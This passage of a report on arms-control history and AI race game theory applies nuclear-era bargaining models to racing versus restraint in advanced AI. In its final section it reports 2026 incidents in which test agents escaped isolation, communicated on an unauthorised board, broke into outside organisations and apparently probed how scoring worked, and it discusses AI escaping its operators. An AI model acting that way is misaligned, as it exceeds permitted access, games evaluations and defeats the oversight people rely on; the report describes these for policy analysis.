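President Gerald Ford met that demand when he and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, and 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs. Brezhnev stopped insisting that American aircraft in Europe should count, and Ford accepted that the Soviet Union would keep its very large missiles, which had no American equivalent. Jackson then complained that the ceilings were too high.

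An equal limit can require one side to give up more weapons than the other. SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in June 1979, would have lowered each side's limit to 2,250 launchers and bombers. The Soviet Union had 2,504 at the time and the United States had 2,283, so the Soviets would have had to scrap 254 and the Americans 33. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because Carter asked it to wait after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments broadly observed its limits until 1986.

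### From the INF Treaty to the end of New START

In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that both sides give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of these and the United States none, so Moscow refused. American missiles began arriving in Western Europe in 1983, which gave Washington something to trade. Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed much deeper cuts at Reykjavik in October 1986, but, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

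Gorbachev soon separated the two issues, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side send inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had many such missiles.

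The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, followed in 1991, and New START in 2010. Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*, summarising an article in *Foreign Affairs*, credits arms control agreements with helping to cut the two countries' stockpiles by about 80 per cent.

| Agreement | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | 1,710 missile launchers | 2,358 missile launchers |
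| ABM Treaty, as amended in 1974 | 100 interceptors at one site | The same |
| Vladivostok, 1974 | 2,400 launchers and bombers | The same |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 846 missiles destroyed | 1,846 missiles destroyed |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | The same |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers | The same |

New START weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, The Republic reports. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. Russia also stopped sending the data and notifications the treaty required, and the United States found it noncompliant. State Department reports found no large-scale activity above the limits, but the department thought Russia might have slightly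 exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its main limits informally for another year, and President Donald Trump had called this a good idea, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington never formally replied. Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

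Trump's reasons combined both realist objections. He called the treaty badly negotiated and said Russia was violating it "grossly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026). American findings partly supported the charge of violation: Russia was in noncompliance but not far above the limits. His complaint about the terms also had some substance, because New START did not cover short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, called this an "intolerable disadvantage".

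He also wanted limits on China, whose arsenal was growing quickly. In October, Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia had no treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on new limits, and that Washington would accept limits only if China joined. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. It has about 620 warheads to Russia's 5,420, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*, citing the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. On 19 November the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

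### Mutual vulnerability

Jervis, in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), and Waltz, in articles of the same period, argued that nuclear weapons had made most comparisons of strength pointless. Under mutual vulnerability, where each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first, a government gains very little from another thousand warheads and has little reason to mind if its rival builds more.

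In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, published the Pentagon's estimates of the damage that different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union.

| Warheads that reach their targets | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
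| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

The last 800 warheads would kill a further 8 per cent of the population and destroy almost no more industry. A leader not deterred by the first 800 would hardly be deterred by the rest. By Powell's reasoning, war had become so destructive that no plausible gap in weapons made an attack worthwhile.

For the same reason, mutual vulnerability makes cheating less tempting. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, where successful cheating brought a prize of 100, the agreement held only if the other side had at least a 31 per cent chance of detecting failed attempts. If mutual vulnerability cuts the prize to 50, the agreement holds even if the other side detects none of them.

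The ABM Treaty is the strongest case for this explanation. Working missile defences would have weakened each side's ability to retaliate, so both would have needed more weapons. By limiting defences, the two governments preserved the mutual vulnerability that made gaps in offensive weapons tolerable. The breakdown at Reykjavik also fits, since Gorbachev would not make deep cuts while Reagan was planning a missile shield. Trump's proposed shield, Golden Dome, has raised the same issue again. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls its more ambitious, space-based elements incompatible with accepting mutual vulnerability.

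The explanation works less well for offensive weapons. If extra warheads were nearly worthless, Congress had no reason to care about 648 launchers, and neither side had reason to add thousands of warheads after 1972, but both did. Henry Kissinger, who directed the SALT negotiations for Nixon, asked reporters in 1974, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" but later disowned the remark. Defenders of the theory can say that politicians misunderstood the weapons, and Jervis did think much of American nuclear policy illogical. But that would make it a theory of how governments should have behaved, and another theory would be needed to explain what they did.

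Mutual vulnerability also doesn't explain why the two sides needed treaties. A government that believed extra missiles were useless could have stopped building them on its own. Treaties were most useful where one side feared that the other might escape vulnerability, as with missile defence.

### Cooperation as self-help

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) gave arms control three aims: making war less likely, making it less destructive if it came, and reducing the cost of preparing for it. A selfish state can want all three even if it neither trusts nor likes its rival. Glaser's "Realists as Optimists" argued from realist premises that a state seeking security will choose limits over an arms race when it thinks the risk of being cheated is smaller than the risk of losing the race or provoking its rival.

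The ABM Treaty again fits this explanation well. American and Soviet officials doubted that missile defences were worth their cost, because an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. The United States finished its one permitted site in 1975 and closed it within months. The September 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war also required no sacrifice that either side minded and gave neither an advantage. It is one of the few agreements that outlasted New START.

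A theory of stabilising self-help would predict an early ban on MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile and so encourage attack. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker can destroy 500 silos but uses all its missiles. If each has three, it can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. Each side then has reason to fear a surprise attack, and in a crisis it may be tempted to fire before it loses its missiles. The superpowers limited launchers and left MIRVs alone, which may have made this problem worse by encouraging them to put more warheads on each missile.

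In a 1985 article, Schelling himself complained that negotiators since 1972 had become preoccupied with numbers and lost sight of which weapons made war more likely. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never came into force. The self-help account therefore explains why agreement was possible, and it explains the ABM Treaty, but it has more trouble explaining the limits the superpowers chose for offensive weapons.

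### Arms control as competition

John Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) argues from American records that Nixon and Kissinger accepted limits on the quantity of weapons, where the Soviet Union was building faster, so that the United States could pull ahead in quality, especially in MIRVs and accuracy. Brendan Rittenhouse Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) argues more broadly that many American officials never believed mutual vulnerability was secure, and sought better ways to find and destroy Soviet forces even as they negotiated. Limits on numbers moved the race towards technology, where these officials expected to win.

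SALT I supports this reading. The United States had no plans to add launchers, so it gave up little by freezing them, and the freeze did not restrict its active MIRV programme. Nixon also traded away a missile defence programme that Congress might have cancelled. It had survived a 1969 Senate vote only because the vice-president broke a tie. Later treaties followed a similar pattern. The INF Treaty did not limit American air- and sea-launched missiles, and the United States kept sea-launched cruise missiles, another area of American strength, out of START I's binding limits.

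Soviet leaders signed the same agreements, yet no treaty could have improved both sides' positions if only the gap between them had counted. Competitive arms control can therefore explain the agreements only if the two governments valued weapons differently or had different expectations about the future. Some evidence suggests they did. Soviet leaders put great weight on numbers of weapons and on American recognition of the Soviet Union as an equal, and the Soviet Union could build MIRVs of its own later.

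The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in 1975. Its missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads, and by the end of the decade American planners feared that these could destroy American missiles in their silos. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of MIRVs would be like. A treaty that steers an arms race towards one side's strengths helps that side only while those strengths last, which in this case was a few years. The competitive reading explains American intentions in SALT I better than any other, but it explains the outcome less well.

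### Holding down everyone else

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together. It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman interpret the treaty as a bargain between the superpowers to keep nuclear weapons from other countries.

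The Non-Proliferation Treaty matches Snidal's account of why relative gains can favour cooperation. It preserved both superpowers' lead over other states without letting either gain on the other. Moscow particularly wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany, and Washington was willing to press West Germany, its ally, to sign. China and France refused to join until 1992, and India, which has never joined, called the treaty discriminatory. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

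This account explains the NPT better than the others do, but it does not explain the limits the superpowers placed on themselves, which did not directly restrain third countries. The treaty and these limits were linked, because other countries were unlikely to keep accepting permanent inferiority if the superpowers ignored their side of the bargain. On the day the NPT opened for signature, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the superpowers would begin talks on missiles. But the link was loose, since most other members stayed in the treaty even though the superpowers had enormous arsenals for its first two decades.

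Since then the members have agreed on less. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records that the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the failures to disputes over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station in 2022, and Iran in 2026. The nuclear powers' failure to disarm did not directly cause any of these breakdowns, though it adds to the resentment.

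### Why some talks failed

Steve Weber's *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.-Soviet Arms Control* (1991) compares the ABM talks, which succeeded, with those on MIRVs, which failed, and on anti-satellite weapons, which achieved little. All three involved the same two rivals under the same anarchy, so anarchy cannot explain the difference. Weber attributes it to American strategy. The two sides cooperated when Washington held back while making clear it would go ahead if Moscow did not do the same. Washington instead went ahead with MIRVs during the talks and deployed the first ones in 1970.

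Relative gains offer a competing explanation for the MIRV failure. In 1970 the United States proposed banning both testing and deployment, with inspections. It had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, so the ban would have left the Americans with knowledge the Soviets lacked. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing, which would have let it catch up. Each proposal favored the side that made it, and each side could reject the other's as impossible to verify. American restraint might have changed Soviet calculations, but Weber's three cases are too few to show that strategy mattered more than the American lead in testing.

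Fearon argues that a long-lasting agreement is easier to enforce but harder to bargain over, which suggests another reason for delay. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* he treats the early arms race as a costly standoff, in which each side held out because it expected the other to give in first. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining advantage for little in return. On Fearon's reading, Washington wanted an agreement but expected better terms later, whereas other scholars had concluded that it was in deadlock, meaning that it preferred an arms race to any agreement.

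Fearon finds that the SALT negotiators argued mainly over which missiles to count and at what levels, and over the number and placement of missile defences. Cheating was less of an issue because satellites could check most of what they were discussing. He adds that American military officers sometimes objected to monitoring when they really disliked the terms. Critics of New START also objected to both the monitoring and the terms, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which objection a government would drop if the other were met.

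The different durations of the 1972 agreements partly support his argument. The two sides accepted unequal numbers of offensive launchers for only five years, and took seven more to write a longer treaty. Yet they negotiated the ABM Treaty, which had no end date, in the same two and a half years as the launcher agreement. Neither side expected to gain much by holding out for a better deal on defences that it doubted would work.

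Fearon also distinguishes hard bargaining from a relative-gains problem, which arises only if a state could use its larger gain to extort more later and the parties cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the existing balance. Negotiators can fairly easily preserve the balance in a missile treaty by changing the numerical limits. Most of the quarrels over SALT therefore look like hard bargaining. Both sides wanted a better deal, and several possible deals would have endangered neither.

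### What had changed since 1946

Three conditions that helped make agreement possible in 1972 were missing when the Baruch Plan failed. One was rough parity. In 1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so either a freeze or a ban would have affected them unequally. In the 1950s Dulles could still think that time favored the United States. By 1972 neither government could expect to regain a decisive lead at an acceptable cost, and equality was an obvious basis for a settlement.

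That settlement is harder to reach among three countries. If Washington wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Moscow insisted on as many as Washington, both demands could be met only if China had none.

Satellites were the second condition, because they could replace much of the on-site inspection Moscow had feared since 1946. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev compared an inspector to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the need for inspectors by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. American satellites had begun photographing Soviet territory in 1960, and by the end of the decade both sides could count silos and missile submarines without entering each other's country.

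Satellites could see launchers but not the warheads inside a missile, so the superpowers counted launchers. The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles because they were hard to count, according to Aerospace Corporation (2021), but could only state its objection formally. By November 1975, a joint draft of SALT II, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, had a separate protocol on verifying MIRVs. The final treaty counted every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as if it carried them.

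The third condition was experience with the weapon. In 1946 nobody knew how soon others would build the bomb, how powerful it could become, or whether rockets could carry it across an ocean. By 1972 both sides had tested hundreds of weapons and spent years planning for their use, so negotiators could estimate how much military strength they would give up with each concession. They could not do this for a technology whose military value was still unknown, as much of frontier AI's military value is now. The talks on MIRVs, the newest weapon under discussion, failed, and only one side had tested them. Missile defence was also fairly new, but both countries had built enough of it to doubt that it worked.

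## Does a risk shared by all override the competition?

The superpowers had measured the effects of the weapons they bargained over, but nobody has measured the danger of losing control of advanced AI. If that danger is real, it threatens every country, including whichever one is ahead. Advocates of restraint conclude that governments should put reducing this danger above competing for advantage. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued for this on realist grounds, reasoning that no state can outlive humanity, so a threat to humanity threatens every state's survival.

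Katzke and Futerman quote Sears and agree with his premise, but show why his conclusion may not follow. Suppose the American government is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the government thinks these outcomes equally bad, it will build. The physicist Arthur Compton ranked such outcomes differently when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, but few governments have said anything similar.

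### Adding a shared loss to Grieco's formula

The model below is this report's own illustration and uses the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating means holding back from stronger AI, and defecting means racing to build it. Racing may cause a catastrophe, in which case each state's payoff is −*L*. Otherwise, each state values the outcome by Grieco's formula. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe when one state races and *q* the chance when both do. If neither races, the chance is zero.

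| Outcome for a state | Value |
|---|---|
| It races while its rival holds back | (1 − *p*)(5 + 5*k*) − *pL* |
| Both hold back | 3 |
| Both race | (1 − *q*) − *qL* |
| It holds back while its rival races | −5*k*(1 − *p*) − *pL* |

Let *k* be 1 and *L* be 90, so that the catastrophe is thirty times as bad as joint restraint is good. Racing alone is then worth 10 − 100*p*, which falls below 3 when *p* is above 7 per cent. Above that level of risk, a state does better to hold back if its rival is holding back. If *k* is zero, racing alone is worth 5 − 95*p*, which falls below 3 when *p* is above about 2 per cent. Concern for relative gains therefore raises the risk that a state will accept, but does not make it indifferent to risk.

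Now suppose the rival is already racing, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent with one racer and 15 per cent with two. Holding back is worth 0.9 × (−5) − 0.1 × 90, or −13.5. Joining the race is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 90, or −12.65. The state races, although this raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 15 per cent. It would hold back only if the risk with two racers were above about 16 per cent.

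| Outcome for a state (*k* = 1, *L* = 90) | Risk of 5% from one racer, 7.5% from two | Risk of 10% from one, 15% from two | Risk of 10% from one, 20% from two |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival holds back | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | −5.83 | −12.65 | −17.2 |
| It holds back while its rival races | −9.25 | −13.5 | −13.5 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Holding back is always better |

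In the middle column, the shared risk turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Two states that were holding back would continue to do so, but two that were racing would keep racing, even though each would gain 15.65 if both stopped. This is still a large improvement on the prisoner's dilemma, where a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Here a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 22 per cent chance that its rival will.

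The race continues in the middle column because the state cares about relative gains. If *k* were zero, holding back against a racing rival would be worth −9, which is better than −12.65, so the state would stop on its own.

A larger catastrophe makes a state less willing to add to the danger. If *L* were 900 instead of 90, the state would stop racing once the risk from two racers exceeded 10.6 per cent. But if a second racer adds nothing to the risk, the state keeps racing however large *L* is, because the chance of catastrophe is the same whether or not it races, and without a catastrophe it gets 1 by racing and −5 by stopping.

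### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) poses this question as a simpler game. Two parties must each decide whether to let an AI system design its own successors. A party that does so receives a benefit of 1 and causes an expected damage of *r* to both.

If the damage from two such projects adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between one half and 1. Above 1, neither party should start, whatever the other does. If the second project adds no damage, the game is never a prisoner's dilemma. Both parties gain from going ahead when *r* is below 1, and above 1 they are in a stag hunt. Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two tenants in a duplex house that may contain extremely flammable materials. Neither would light candles if he lived there alone, but if his neighbour is lighting them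 anyway, he may as well enjoy his own. It would be odd for tenants to start out this way, but Conitzer suggests that they could drift into it if both had always lit tiny candles and then only very large ones were available.

He thinks the truth is probably between the two extremes. In the model above, if each racer had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the combined risk would be 19 per cent and both would stop. A combined risk of 15 per cent implies that the dangers partly overlap. That is plausible if both countries use similar methods, since a flaw that defeats one laboratory's controls would probably defeat the other's too.

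In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan (2025) considers a risk that rival states share completely. He compares deploying a powerful AI system first with letting a rival do so. The chance of ruin is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison. Suppose a system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, costs 10 to deploy, and brings its whole benefit to whoever deploys first. A state does better by going first once the prize is worth more than 12.5. If each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, however, deployment is worth its expected cost only when the prize exceeds 262.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper limit of the region to 512.5, but a state still does better by going first at any prize above 12.5.

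This result holds only if the rival would deploy when the state does not. If both would wait, waiting avoids catastrophe, and the cost of catastrophe is a reason to wait. Tan says his model describes a race already under way, and contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which states choose before the race begins. In their model, joint restraint becomes stable once the cost of losing control outweighs the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible because, in a stag hunt, a large shared loss can keep states from starting a race but may not stop one that has begun.

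Fear of catastrophe can even speed up a race if each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. Deploying before its rival then reduces its expected loss by 100. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger its reason to deploy first. Tan attributes the same reasoning to those heads of American AI companies who justify racing by saying they care more about safety than their rivals do, a claim that can be true of at most one competitor.

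### The race as a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman use the term "trust dilemma" for what the first section called a stag hunt. They grant what advocates of racing believe, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and seek above all to survive. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race would threaten the survival of the states that take part. They do not try to show that superintelligence is near or that it would escape control.

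One danger is that a rival would attack before the project was finished. A government could avoid this if the rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but that would be very hard at the necessary scale. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but this would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

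If the project escaped attack, its owner would have to keep control of a system able to overpower a great power's armed forces, including the owner's. The sudden jump in capability that a decisive advantage requires would make this harder, because methods of control that worked before the jump might fail after it, and there would be little time to find new ones.

The last danger is domestic. Whoever commanded the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could use it to end the democracy that an American victory was supposed to defend.

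The first two arguments are strong against an advocate of racing who expects a sudden and decisive advantage. The domestic danger probably matters less to governments, because a leader who expects to control the system may not see greater personal power as a drawback. It is also smaller for a one-party state, which has fewer checks and balances to lose. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is conditional, since each state prefers restraint only if its rival is restrained and otherwise prefers to race.

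Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing and turn it into a stag hunt by changing the payoffs one at a time. The original payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0. The danger of catastrophe lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Doubts about a decisive advantage lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. The benefits of working together raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5. The authors warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

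The first of these changes does not alter the game. A mutual race worth 1 is still better than being left behind, and racing alone is still better than joint restraint, so both states still race. The stag hunt depends on the other two changes, to the rewards of winning and of cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have given the danger more weight, because a state that races alone can also lose control of its system, and in the model above this risk removes the temptation to cheat.

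They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race too. If they are right, a small effect on the rival could be enough to justify holding back, since the state in the middle column needs only a 22 per cent chance that its rival will do the same.

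They also argue that racing raises the risk itself. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it, and so less time to learn how to control the next. Much safety research consists of tests that reveal when a system is too dangerous to use, and these tests do little good if the developer cannot stop without falling behind.

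### What the race models disagree about

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

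Their formulas give the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as going from the least capable to the most capable would.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any team's capability, including its own | 50% | 80% |
| Every team knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

More competitors generally make disaster more likely, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. Better information also tends to increase the danger, since a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

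Halving enmity reduces the risk of disaster with two teams from 50 per cent to zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, and from 67 to 42 per cent if everyone does. Enmity is close to zero when a disaster would be far worse than a rival's victory, so in this model too a greater shared danger makes teams more careful. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

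Later work has revised the finding on information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how states invest in safety when they are unequally capable and unsure of each other's strength. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes close to reversing the 2013 result. In its model, two firms choose over time how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace, and the danger grows as the leading firm moves further ahead of what researchers know how to make safe. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that speeds up in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

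In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only frighten them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm watches the other and can respond to a burst of speed by speeding up too, so a secret burst is more tempting than an open one. Governments negotiating a long agreement are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, while a government making a single hurried decision about a rival's breakthrough is closer to Armstrong's teams.

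Fudenberg and Koh also find that the firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, the racing equilibrium disappears, and in the equilibrium they construct, firms that are level keep to the pace of safety research. In between, either outcome is possible, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety research helps restraint but does not guarantee it, since racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. They model profit-seeking companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The restraint they describe is awkward for a state worried about relative gains, because whenever one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader eventually pauses and gives up its lead for the sake of safety.

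The state in second place may be the main obstacle to a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. It expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

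Suppose two equal states compete for a prize that goes wholly to the winner, and there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. By the paper's formulas, each state will pause alongside the other if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. To pause while the other races, it would have to think a catastrophe 8.9 times as bad. The second threshold is much higher because the racing rival will probably win anyway, so pausing alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent.

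If one state is well ahead, with an 88 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike, it will pause once the cost reaches 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The follower races until the cost reaches 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

An experiment published in July supports this emphasis on the follower. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind were driven to develop unsafely. In each round of the game, a player does better by developing unsafely whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. But unsafe play also builds up a risk that a player will lose everything, and once that risk exceeds about 13 per cent, two safe players do better over the whole race than two unsafe ones. Each player's risk is their own, however, and a player who falls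 behind might behave differently if the disaster would also strike the leader.

### Realists who thought the bomb had made the state obsolete

Some realists concluded long ago that a shared danger had overridden the competition between states. John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma", argued in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) that people accepted the authority of states because states could protect them behind defensible borders. Bombers and nuclear missiles could pass over any border, so even the strongest state could no longer provide that protection.

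Hans Morgenthau, the most influential American realist of the generation before Waltz, came to a similar view. In his introduction to a 1966 edition of David Mitrany's *A Working Peace System*, he wrote that the nation-state had become obsolete because it could no longer protect its members' lives. He had long believed that lasting peace needed a world state, but that humanity could not yet create one because there was no world community to support it.

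Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) starts from the principle that people need common government wherever they can quickly do each other mortal harm. Gunpowder and railways extended that area from cities to continents, and nuclear weapons extended it to the whole planet. Deudney wants states to bind one another through arms control that makes nuclear weapons hard to use quickly, rather than form a world state, which could become a tyranny with no neighbour to restrain it. He and Devanshu Singh applied the argument to superintelligence in 2024, and Katzke and Futerman draw on that work to support their fear that no constitution could contain such power.

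These arguments did badly as forecasts. States kept their weapons and their independence, and Herz conceded in 1968 that the territorial state was not disappearing. Governments found a way to live with the danger while still competing, because under mutual vulnerability each could protect itself by threatening to retaliate.

Deterrence offers no such protection against loss of control, because a government can deter an enemy from launching missiles but not a foreign AI system from escaping its operators. Herz's argument that borders no longer protect anyone therefore fits AI better than it fit nuclear weapons. Tan starts from the same fact but reaches a conclusion Deudney would not welcome. A state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives, so the prospect of a worse war gives it more reason to wait, whereas waiting protects nobody in Tan's AI race, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe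 does not encourage restraint. Because no state can protect itself from another's loss of control, the case for common control is stronger, but it is also harder for one state to act on that case alone.

### How far the nuclear parallel holds

By the 1960s, American officials could estimate how many Soviet citizens a given number of warheads would kill, but estimates of AI risk rest on judgement and differ widely. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15 per cent partly from surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale, while the rest thought the chance lower. Two governments that read the same evidence differently could therefore face different games. In the model above, a government that puts the risk from one racer at 5 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts it at 10 per cent is in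 a stag hunt.

Even people who share the fear may disagree about what they are afraid of. In October 2026, at an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would be reasonable to let AI improve itself. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants had quite different futures in mind. A treaty would need a more settled description of the danger.

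Timing also favours racing because, as Catalini and colleagues put it, the risk of domination by a rival is immediate, while the risk from a system with the wrong goals lies in the future. If a government gives a later catastrophe half the weight of a present one, *L* falls from 90 to 45. Racing alone then becomes tempting again at any risk below about 13 per cent, and the stag hunt in the middle column becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

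A nuclear war would have come from an enemy's decision, but an AI catastrophe could come from a state's own laboratory. This ought to encourage caution, since a state can reduce the danger by its own efforts. It can also encourage confidence, because a government that trusts its scientists may think disaster happens only to careless rivals. Firing a missile at an enemy that can fire back brings nothing worth having, while an AI system that stays under control could bring enormous wealth and military strength. A government therefore has to weigh the danger against that potential gain as well as against its fear of falling behind.

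AI has also had no catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima, although incidents in 2026 made part of the danger much more visible. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

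These incidents fall short of loss of control, because the companies could stop the agents and change how they ran them. Conitzer thinks the danger to computer security is now undeniable, but notes that people still disagree about how much responsibility lies with the AI and how much with the people who instruct it and choose its environment. He finds less direct evidence that an AI could design a much stronger successor on its own, which the worst scenarios require.

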